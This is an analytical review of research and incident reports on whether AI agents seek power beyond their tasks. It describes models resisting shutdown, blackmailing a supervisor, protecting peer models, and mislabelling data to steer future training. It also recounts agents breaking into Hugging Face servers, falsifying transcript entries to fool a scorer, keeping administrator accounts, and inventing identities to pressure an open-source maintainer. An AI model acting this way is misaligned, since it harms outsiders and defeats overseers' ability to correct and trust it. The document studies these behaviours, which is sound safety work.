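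Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think a shutdown would do anything but interrupt it. He is more surprised that clearer instructions didn't always work. When the user told the models to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even at the expense of its current task lowered the rate only to 67%. The rate fell to 2% only when the user said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

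Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports a test in which a similarly strict instruction raised Grok 4's resistance to shutdown from 93% to 97%. Palisade also varied whether the instruction appeared in the user's message or in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts), which may explain why the two results are opposite.

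Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro from July 2025. The researchers used a stricter measure than Palisade's, counting a model as compliant only if it immediately requested the next problem. A model that first stopped to save its answers counted as failing. They ran each version 1,000 times.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
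|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions, and this is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| The original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

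The researchers explained how to comply because Gemini had sometimes done nothing at all, thinking that this was the way to accept a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, in about 500 runs each. (A thousand runs without a failure still leave room for a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.)

The last row is the most informative about how much power the goal requires. Once the model has submitted its answers, staying on no longer helps with the task, and the resistance disappears even under the original instructions. A model that valued survival for its own sake would have had as much reason to resist as before, and so would one like Bostrom's paperclip maker, which keeps running to check its work. In this environment, the model seems to resist no more than the task requires.

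Palisade's follow-up also found that clearer instructions reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it. When Google DeepMind's researchers tried Palisade's wording in their own environment, it reduced resistance less than their wording did. BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a small one-week replication, leaves open whether resistance could return under DeepMind's wording without the instructions becoming obviously ambiguous again.

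### Was the instruction unclear?

The DeepMind researchers blame the user's ambiguous instructions, which asked for two incompatible things without ranking them. A reader of their post objected that the warning was fairly clear, since someone told to take a maths quiz and to let go of their pen if anyone tries to take it wouldn't hide the pen. One of the researchers replied that an escape room was a better comparison. A player who is about to pick up a key when a voice announces that taking it will end the game early may well wonder whether the voice is part of the puzzle.

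Gemini's written reasoning supports this to some extent. In 33% of the runs where it did not comply at once, the reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. With advance warning, Gemini failed to comply at once less often, but this possibility appeared in 89% of those failures. Some of the resistance may therefore have come from a model treating getting past the shutdown as its assignment.

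Another reader thought the model understood that staying on would help, but gave more weight to an explicit order. On this view, the experiment shows instrumental convergence, and an instruction about shutdown removes only one of many unwanted ways for a model to pursue its goal. A researcher replied by distinguishing a narrow form of convergence, in which a model stays on because its current task requires it, from a general form, in which training makes a model preserve itself whatever it is doing. He saw evidence only for the narrow form. The reader thought the distinction mattered little, since a model that works out the value of staying on separately for each task will resist shutdown in nearly all of them.

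The distinction does matter for a bounded task, because the model's narrow reason to keep running ends when the task is finished, as it did in the last row of the table. The reader's worry applies better to open-ended jobs, where that reason persists. Even there, much depends on whether a plain instruction can override the reason, and so far it usually has. Thorstad adds that whether a model complied or resisted in Palisade's task made no serious difference to anyone, and that one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance.

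### Blackmail in a fictional office

A model that blackmails a supervisor gains a different kind of power, influence over a person. In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments in which models worked as agents in fictional companies. According to *I must delete the evidence* (2026), the model had access to a company's emails, which the researchers could use to introduce a conflict with its assigned goal or a plan to replace it. In the best-known case, Claude 4 learned that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

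If the company plans to abandon the agent's goal, blackmail could protect that goal. But if the company only plans to install a new model that will do the same work, blackmail goes beyond what the task requires. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* reports that models sometimes resorted to blackmail when replacement was the only threat, which the task doesn't easily explain. Explicit safety warnings in the prompt didn't reliably prevent harmful behaviour.

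Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute the behavior to the model's training rather than to need or a drive to survive. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats, with no practice at using tools independently. They argue that the model therefore treated the office scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it had learned to expect from an AI in one. In a related test, in which an agent could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

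They tested the explanation by training a model on fictional stories about AIs that behave well, together with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should act. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Training on examples of an AI turning down similar temptations helped surprisingly little, reducing the rate of harmful behaviour in three tests from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

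These results suggest that imitation and gaps in training explain the behaviour better than instrumental convergence does, at least for Claude. They don't rule out that a model also reasons about what it would lose by being replaced. An AI that blackmails people because it has read about AIs doing so is still dangerous, but its behaviour is poor evidence about what a goal requires.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of runs, but no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in this evaluation. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test, so Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. Anthropic did not train its later models on such scenarios, so their scores are stronger evidence, although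 their training data may have included descriptions of the experiment.

### The same questions at different stages of training

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, so it is a natural place to look for instrumental behaviour. He and colleagues (2025) created a benchmark called InstrumentalEval to ask whether this kind of training makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its 76 tasks cover six kinds of behaviour:

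- avoiding shutdown
- breaking into computer systems
- running copies of itself
- hiding unwanted behaviour
- pretending to share people's aims
- deceiving people in other ways

A second model reads each answer and judges whether it expresses instrumental reasoning.

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave these tasks to sixteen versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, saved at different points in its training. The final stage of training used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths and coding.

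| Point in training | Tasks with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 38.2% |
| 200 steps into reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
| 800 steps | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

Comparing only the first and last versions would have hidden the rise in between. From the first to the last, instrumental reasoning disappeared from 13 tasks and appeared in 3 new ones. A larger version of the model also ended lower than it began, going from 35.5% to 22.4%.

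The levels are less reliable than the trend. A second judge agreed with the first on 69% of answers on average, and on only 55% at the peak. The researchers also cut off each answer at 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text). If later versions reasoned for longer, some might have reached the limit before proposing anything, which would lower their scores. The training rewarded correct answers to self-contained problems, where survival and extra resources would seldom have helped, so reinforcement learning on long jobs might have a different effect.

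On this benchmark, wording has an even larger effect than training. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, added a short instruction to every task for Qwen3, a family of open models. With an instruction to put uninterrupted completion of its objective first, 81.7% of one 30-billion-parameter version's answers contained instrumental strategies. With an instruction to be transparent and accept being overridden, 2.8% did. For the base version of the same size, which was not trained to follow instructions, the figures were 60% and 25%.

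When a model's answers change this much on request, they reflect its instructions more than a settled desire for power. The answers also have no consequences for the model, since it only writes about what it would do. InstrumentalEval can therefore detect whether a model will propose power-seeking, but it can't measure how much power the model would take to finish a job.

### When the permitted route is blocked

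In *Instrumental Choices* (2026), Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko gave ten recent models real tools and seven office tasks, such as preventing a budget shortfall from slowing a cloud service, or submitting analyses before the company retires the machine they run on. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's credits or interfering with the machine's shutdown. Taking the shortcut was usually against the rules. The researchers changed one feature at a time and ran each version 210 times.

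| Version of the tasks | Runs in which the model took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 1.9% |
| The same, but success is critical | 1.9% |
| Success is critical and the model's existence is at stake | 1.4% |
| The rules are vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 17.6% |

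The models took a shortcut in 5.1% of runs across all versions, including one in which they were being watched. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took one in 168 runs each, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in 17.3% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%.

Blocking the official procedure had by far the largest effect. It left the agent unable to finish by permitted means but didn't give it a rival, so an obstacle can increase the power an agent takes even without competition. Most models still accepted failure, completing only 12% of the blocked tasks. When a shortcut was permitted but useless, they took it in just one run out of 210. This counts against the idea that an agent gathers whatever power is available, although these were short jobs, and nothing came afterwards where extra power might have been useful.

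In one blocked task, GLM-5.1 first reduced spending by permitted means but was still 500 credits short. It then transferred exactly the 500 credits it needed from another team without the required approval, and said that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and left the task unfinished.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues examined 83 confirmed cases in which a model took a shortcut to complete its task. The model had first tried the official procedure in 74 of them and had opened a document stating the relevant rule or boundary in 69, so misunderstanding the task is unlikely to explain most of the shortcuts. In a small follow-up, the two Gemini models' behaviour was fairly easy to change. They took the shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked runs, but in only 4 of 18 when given a reminder of the rules or an approved way to report the problem.

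Calling a short office task critical made no difference, but giving a model a larger goal apparently does. In *SchemeArena* (2026), an explicit long-term goal raised the rate of scheming, roughly covertly pursuing a goal against the wishes of the people in charge, to between 74% and 81% in four older models. Extra pressure on top of the goal added little. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that another Google DeepMind team found almost no sabotage for self-preservation once it removed language stressing the goal's importance. Businesses almost never use such language in their prompts. These studies measured different things, but one explanation that would fit both *SchemeArena* and the office tasks is that a long-term goal gives an agent something to protect for longer, whereas calling a short job critical doesn't increase the power needed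 to do it.

### Another model in the room

Other agents can also affect a model without competing with it. In an experiment described in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, four models made decisions about shutdown. GPT-4o tried to preserve itself in 1% of cases when the scenario mentioned no other AI, and in 43% when it included a peer. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figure rose from 2% to 83%.

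A team that includes Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, tested whether models would let a peer model be shut down. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a peer with which it had a good history in 99.7% of trials. Song told Fortune that her team's prompts did not stress the importance of completing a task. Neither competition nor need explains this result well, because the peer is not an opponent and saving it does not obviously help the model do its own work. The model may partly be imitating human writing, in which characters often stand by their companions, but these experiments don't establish that.

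Models can also override people for moral reasons. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed each agent in a simulated AI laboratory that had decided to run an experiment despite the agent's ethical objections. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11 of them. The eleven other models hid an intervention once in 220 runs, but many of them intervened openly. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 7. The agents that intervened were obstructing their assigned task rather than protecting it.

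In another of their experiments, a model had the simple job of labelling whether a second model had followed its operator's instructions. The second model had always refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When told that developers would use this label to discourage such refusals in future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74% of calls. When told that they would instead discourage behaviour labelled "compliant", it gave the wrong label in only 3%.

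Influence over how future models behave is a form of power, and a labelling job doesn't require it. The mislabelling is clearer evidence of models reaching beyond their task than anything in the shutdown experiments, and it happened when they had no rival and nothing kept them from finishing. Some of Opus 4.8's reasoning described the training as a change to future versions of itself, which resembles Bostrom's goal-content integrity. In other cases the models objected only to what the training would teach. The researchers had also chosen subjects on which Claude models tend to have strong views, distress in AI systems and refusals over mass surveillance, and GPT-5.5 mislabelled only 11% of calls. A stricter definition of compliance reduced the rate for Claude Mythos Preview from 86% to 7%, partly because it often declined to give a label.

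### Suspecting a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently from one that thinks its actions have real consequences. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs that the model suspected a test in only 11 of 1,680 transcripts, and in ten of those it took no shortcut. In the simulated laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in 12 of 20 runs, while non-Google models did so in at most 2 of 20. Models may suspect a test without mentioning it, so these figures are lower bounds.

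A model's suspicion that it is being tested could push the results in either direction. During one of the blocked office tasks, a Gemini model reasoned that breaking the rules would mean failing an alignment test, which gave it a reason to follow them. In the maths task, the same kind of suspicion gave Gemini a reason to treat the shutdown as a puzzle and get around it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 7 of the 12 laboratory runs where it voiced suspicion and in 4 of the 8 where it did not, but these are too few runs to show which effect is stronger.

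## AI agents that exceeded their tasks in 2025 and 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and had meant to keep them in isolated environments. Hugging Face was not the target of the exercises, and it was a real company, unlike the companies and people that researchers had invented for the laboratory tests of shutdown and replacement.

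*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) investigates why the agents acted as they did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day.

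### One flag, and many impossible tasks

Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Under the instructions, an agent that used any other method would fail. This goal is bounded because an agent needs only one flag.

Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness didn't give access to the flag. ExploitGym's developers estimate that this applies to 30–40% of the programs. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Blocked tasks had a similar effect in the office experiments of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues.

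The agents could communicate because they all used the same store of software packages, where one of them began to leave messages. About 1,200 agents joined this message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most a few per cent took part in the attack. But of 533 agents already using the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. The messages they read there may have persuaded them, but the board had also attracted agents that were already looking for a way to cheat.

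### A pass they could already have had

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. Wijk and colleagues believe that an agent could have received a perfect score by submitting that flag, because OpenAI didn't check how agents had obtained it. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and mistakenly concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained in the wrong way. Most of what they did afterwards was an attempt to deceive that scorer.

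The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this attempt. The agents hoped its private files would include records of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked. The investigators used an AI model to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
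| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts are rough. The investigators didn't have time to check them closely, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the classifying, was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

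OpenAI describes the motive somewhat differently, saying the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, as Fortune (2026) had also reported in July. Both motives appear in the table, but the investigators judged that about 60% of the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. Many agents were already confident that their task was impossible, and if they were right, there was no legitimate solution to steal. On either account, the agents wanted access to Hugging Face as a means to a score.

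How far the agents exceeded their task depends on whether we count what they needed or what they thought they needed. They needed nothing from Hugging Face, because they could already pass. Their false belief about the scorer implied that they needed something more, and private information about ExploitGym might have supplied it. To predict what agents will do, we have to look at what they think they need, since they act on their beliefs. But agents that want only what a task requires can still take more and more power, without limit, if they are mistaken about what it requires.

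### Forty-one servers

According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They also obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to a single server to administrative access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

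The agents could already read some private datasets before most of this happened. They still sought more access, and Wijk and colleagues found that they often had no clear account of how the attack would help. They hoped to find something interesting to share with the board. The agent that first ran commands on a Hugging Face server reasoned that old logs might contain new ideas, and that it had a large budget left and could help others. Instrumental convergence predicts that agents will reason this way, seeking access because it might be useful for something.

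Other agents stopped when they saw no further use for what they were doing. One of the main coordinators on the board sent others to check whether Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs the agents had to break into. They found no connection, and the coordinator seems to have stopped pursuing the attack, although its transcript ends soon afterwards.

Another agent had prepared to tamper with the grading of its own answer, but dropped the plan after explicitly weighing the risks and benefits, the same trade-off as in the earlier calculation. It estimated that tampering would help only if its simpler cheat failed, which it thought less than 5% likely, and might carry a risk of more than 20% of spoiling its submission.

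Breaking into Hugging Face harmed the company but posed no comparable risk to the agents' own tasks, so even a very small chance of finding a clue could make it worthwhile for them. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account of the incident, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously while mapping out what it could do, Fortune reports. An agent can do a lot of harm this way without any hostility if the harm doesn't count against its score.

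Most of the agents knew that they were exceeding their assignment. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that recognised the activity as malicious and didn't take part. Another considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access and put the idea to the board, where a third agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people to get access). In Carlsmith's terms, the agents had some inhibitions, but most had none against breaking into a company's servers. Wijk and colleagues found that only three to six agents considered alerting a human and that none did so.

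### Was anyone a rival?

No agent's score depended on Hugging Face doing badly, so the agents and the company were not in a zero-sum contest. The company began to resist only after the agents had broken in. When it locked them out on 13 July, some of the remaining agents noticed that their credentials had stopped working and waited, or told the board that this route was closed. By then most of the agents leading the attack had already stopped running, so their response is weak evidence of how the whole group would have reacted to resistance.

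The closest thing the agents had to an opponent was the scorer they imagined. A scorer that looks for cheating and an agent that wants to cheat have opposed interests, and the agents spent much of their effort trying to deceive it. At least 7% of the transcripts contained small entries that the agents had falsified to test ways of deceiving it. Someone who thinks that conflict drives power-seeking could therefore say that the agents faced an adversary. But this conflict gave the agents a reason to take things from an outsider, Hugging Face, which was in the position of the bank that Omohundro's chess robot robs.

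The agents weren't competing with each other either, because one agent passing didn't reduce another's chances. They shared what they found, usually without any clear benefit to their own task. Some even ran experiments on themselves that were likely to end their own runs, so that others could learn from the results. One agent that still had a very large budget worried that it would be giving up its own chance of passing, but others urged it to go ahead and it agreed.

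These sacrifices are hard to reconcile with self-preservation, the first means on Bostrom's list. Many of the volunteers believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway because they had already seen the calculated flag, so they thought they had little to lose. A few risked a run that could still have succeeded. OpenAI had trained the main model to work with other agents, and this training probably explains the behaviour better than its assigned goal, which gave it no reason to care whether other agents passed.

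Even this cooperative group developed some distrust. Agents sometimes overwrote each other's work, and one accidentally posted under another's name. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had begun to sign messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. The signatures were a precaution, like Hobbes's locked chests, and made impersonation harder without giving the signer any power over the others.

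### Spreadsheets and time stamps

Agents in ExploitGym are told to hack, and OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure how well they could do it. An agent that has spent days trying to break into one program may treat another company's servers as part of the same task, much as Gemini sometimes treated a shutdown message as part of the puzzle. The incident is therefore weak evidence about what an agent would do when given an ordinary task such as fetching coffee.

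When OpenAI looked back through its training records, however, it found related behaviour on tasks that had nothing to do with hacking.

| Task | What was missing | What agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a spreadsheet | The linked files were online, and the agent had no internet access | Tried to get internet access and failed |
| Answer a question that required a protein database file | The file was unavailable | One left a note asking other agents for it, and another searched Hugging Face with a stranger's exposed credentials |
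| Publish a post that shows a particular update time | The site offered no way to set the time | Gained full control of the machine and changed the time |

These tasks are close to errands, with bounded goals and nobody trying to stop the agent. They show that an agent can take access nobody gave it even without a rival or an assignment to hack something. All three tasks were also blocked, so they don't show that agents take more than they need. Full control of a computer is much more power than changing one time stamp requires, but it was the method the agent had found that would work, and OpenAI doesn't mention the agent using that control for anything else.

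The agent that changed the time received a reward for doing so. OpenAI says that such rewards can reinforce probing a system for unintended ways in, and that this probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model in the Hugging Face attack. The company had also trained that model to be highly persistent. The longer OpenAI let agents work on ExploitGym, the more likely they were to probe their surroundings and end up on the message board.

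This looks like a habit left over from training, the third explanation in the opening section's table, but it overlaps with instrumental convergence. Training rewarded probing for access on unrelated tasks because access helps with them, which is roughly what Goal Realization claims. An agent trained on enough blocked tasks could learn to seek access in general without reasoning that power is useful. It might then seek access where it no longer helps, just as Langosco's agent collected keys that no longer helped it.

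Instructions seem to largely control how often agents attack outside systems. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often models do this during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the models ran with the standing instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. The original agents also had instructions, but these specified which method would earn a pass. An agent that thinks it can fool the examiner has no reason to treat such an instruction as a limit on what it may do to other people.

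### Pressure on a volunteer

Later that month, agents from two developers went beyond their task in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. The agents had to solve a challenge in a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI had given them internet access so they could download tools, and the developers' filters against misuse were off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

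| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The difference between models is probably smaller than it looks, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for using accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were also part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent.

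That agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one maintainer into approving the change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

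The agent sought influence over a person, which the agents in the Hugging Face attack had ruled out when one of them wanted to send an email. The maintainer wasn't a rival and had no connection with the exercise until the agent approached him. He became an obstacle because the agent's plan required his approval. When the agent met resistance, it tried harder to deceive people, as we would expect if opposition increases the influence a plan needs, but it had created that opposition by choosing the plan.

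AISI's main explanation is that the agent was trying to solve the challenge. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. Those runs resemble the impossible tasks in ExploitGym. In other runs, the agent went beyond the scope even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

Those other runs are some of the best evidence from either incident that agents go beyond what a task requires. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the challenge was difficult and an agent can fail to find a permitted solution even when one exists. The agents also had no instruction to leave outsiders alone, and AISI can't say when or how fully they understood that they were dealing with real people. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct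 "genie behavior". The term fits an agent that follows the literal wording of a request and ignores everything the person making it took for granted.

AISI also reports that no agent tried to break out of its test environment or attack the institute's own systems, although agents often explored what they could reach. An agent seeking as much access as possible would have had reason to try both. These agents directed their efforts at people and projects they thought could help with the challenge.

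### Access that outlasted the task

One possible reading of both incidents is that the agents took what they thought they needed to get a score. Their tasks were difficult or impossible, they looked for anything that might help, and they usually used what they found for that purpose. Nobody has shown that an agent in either incident gathered money, computing power or credentials for a project of its own. On this reading, the agents were reckless about how they pursued their tasks, and how much power they took depended on how hard those tasks were.

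The other reading starts from the fact that agents with ordinary, limited aims hurt people or nearly did. Getting one flag is no more ambitious than making 32 paperclips. Neither Hugging Face nor the maintainer of the open-source project had opposed anyone, yet the agents gained access to Hugging Face and tried to manipulate the maintainer. If an agent will do this for a test score whenever the permitted route fails, its lack of any wish for power beyond the task makes little practical difference to its victims.

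The two readings differ most on access that the agents kept. On 26 June, before the Hugging Face attack, agents in an earlier ExploitGym run gained administrative control of OpenAI's software store and created two administrator accounts to keep their access, according to OpenAI. On 20 July, the company removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. The agents were also interested in shared infrastructure for more than capturing any single flag. One agent reasoned that general capabilities could help the whole community of agents.

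On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in the software store. They used it to regain administrative control and from there reached further into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The earlier agents had in effect accumulated power for later use, whether or not any of them had planned it.

We can't tell from the ExploitGym runs whether an agent would have kept gathering access for itself after passing. Submitting an answer ended its run, so it had no later task to prepare for. Most of the agents leading the attack never submitted one, because they stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, probably when an outside process shut them down. Unlike these agents, an agent that keeps its accounts and credentials from one assignment to the next would have a reason to hold on to them.
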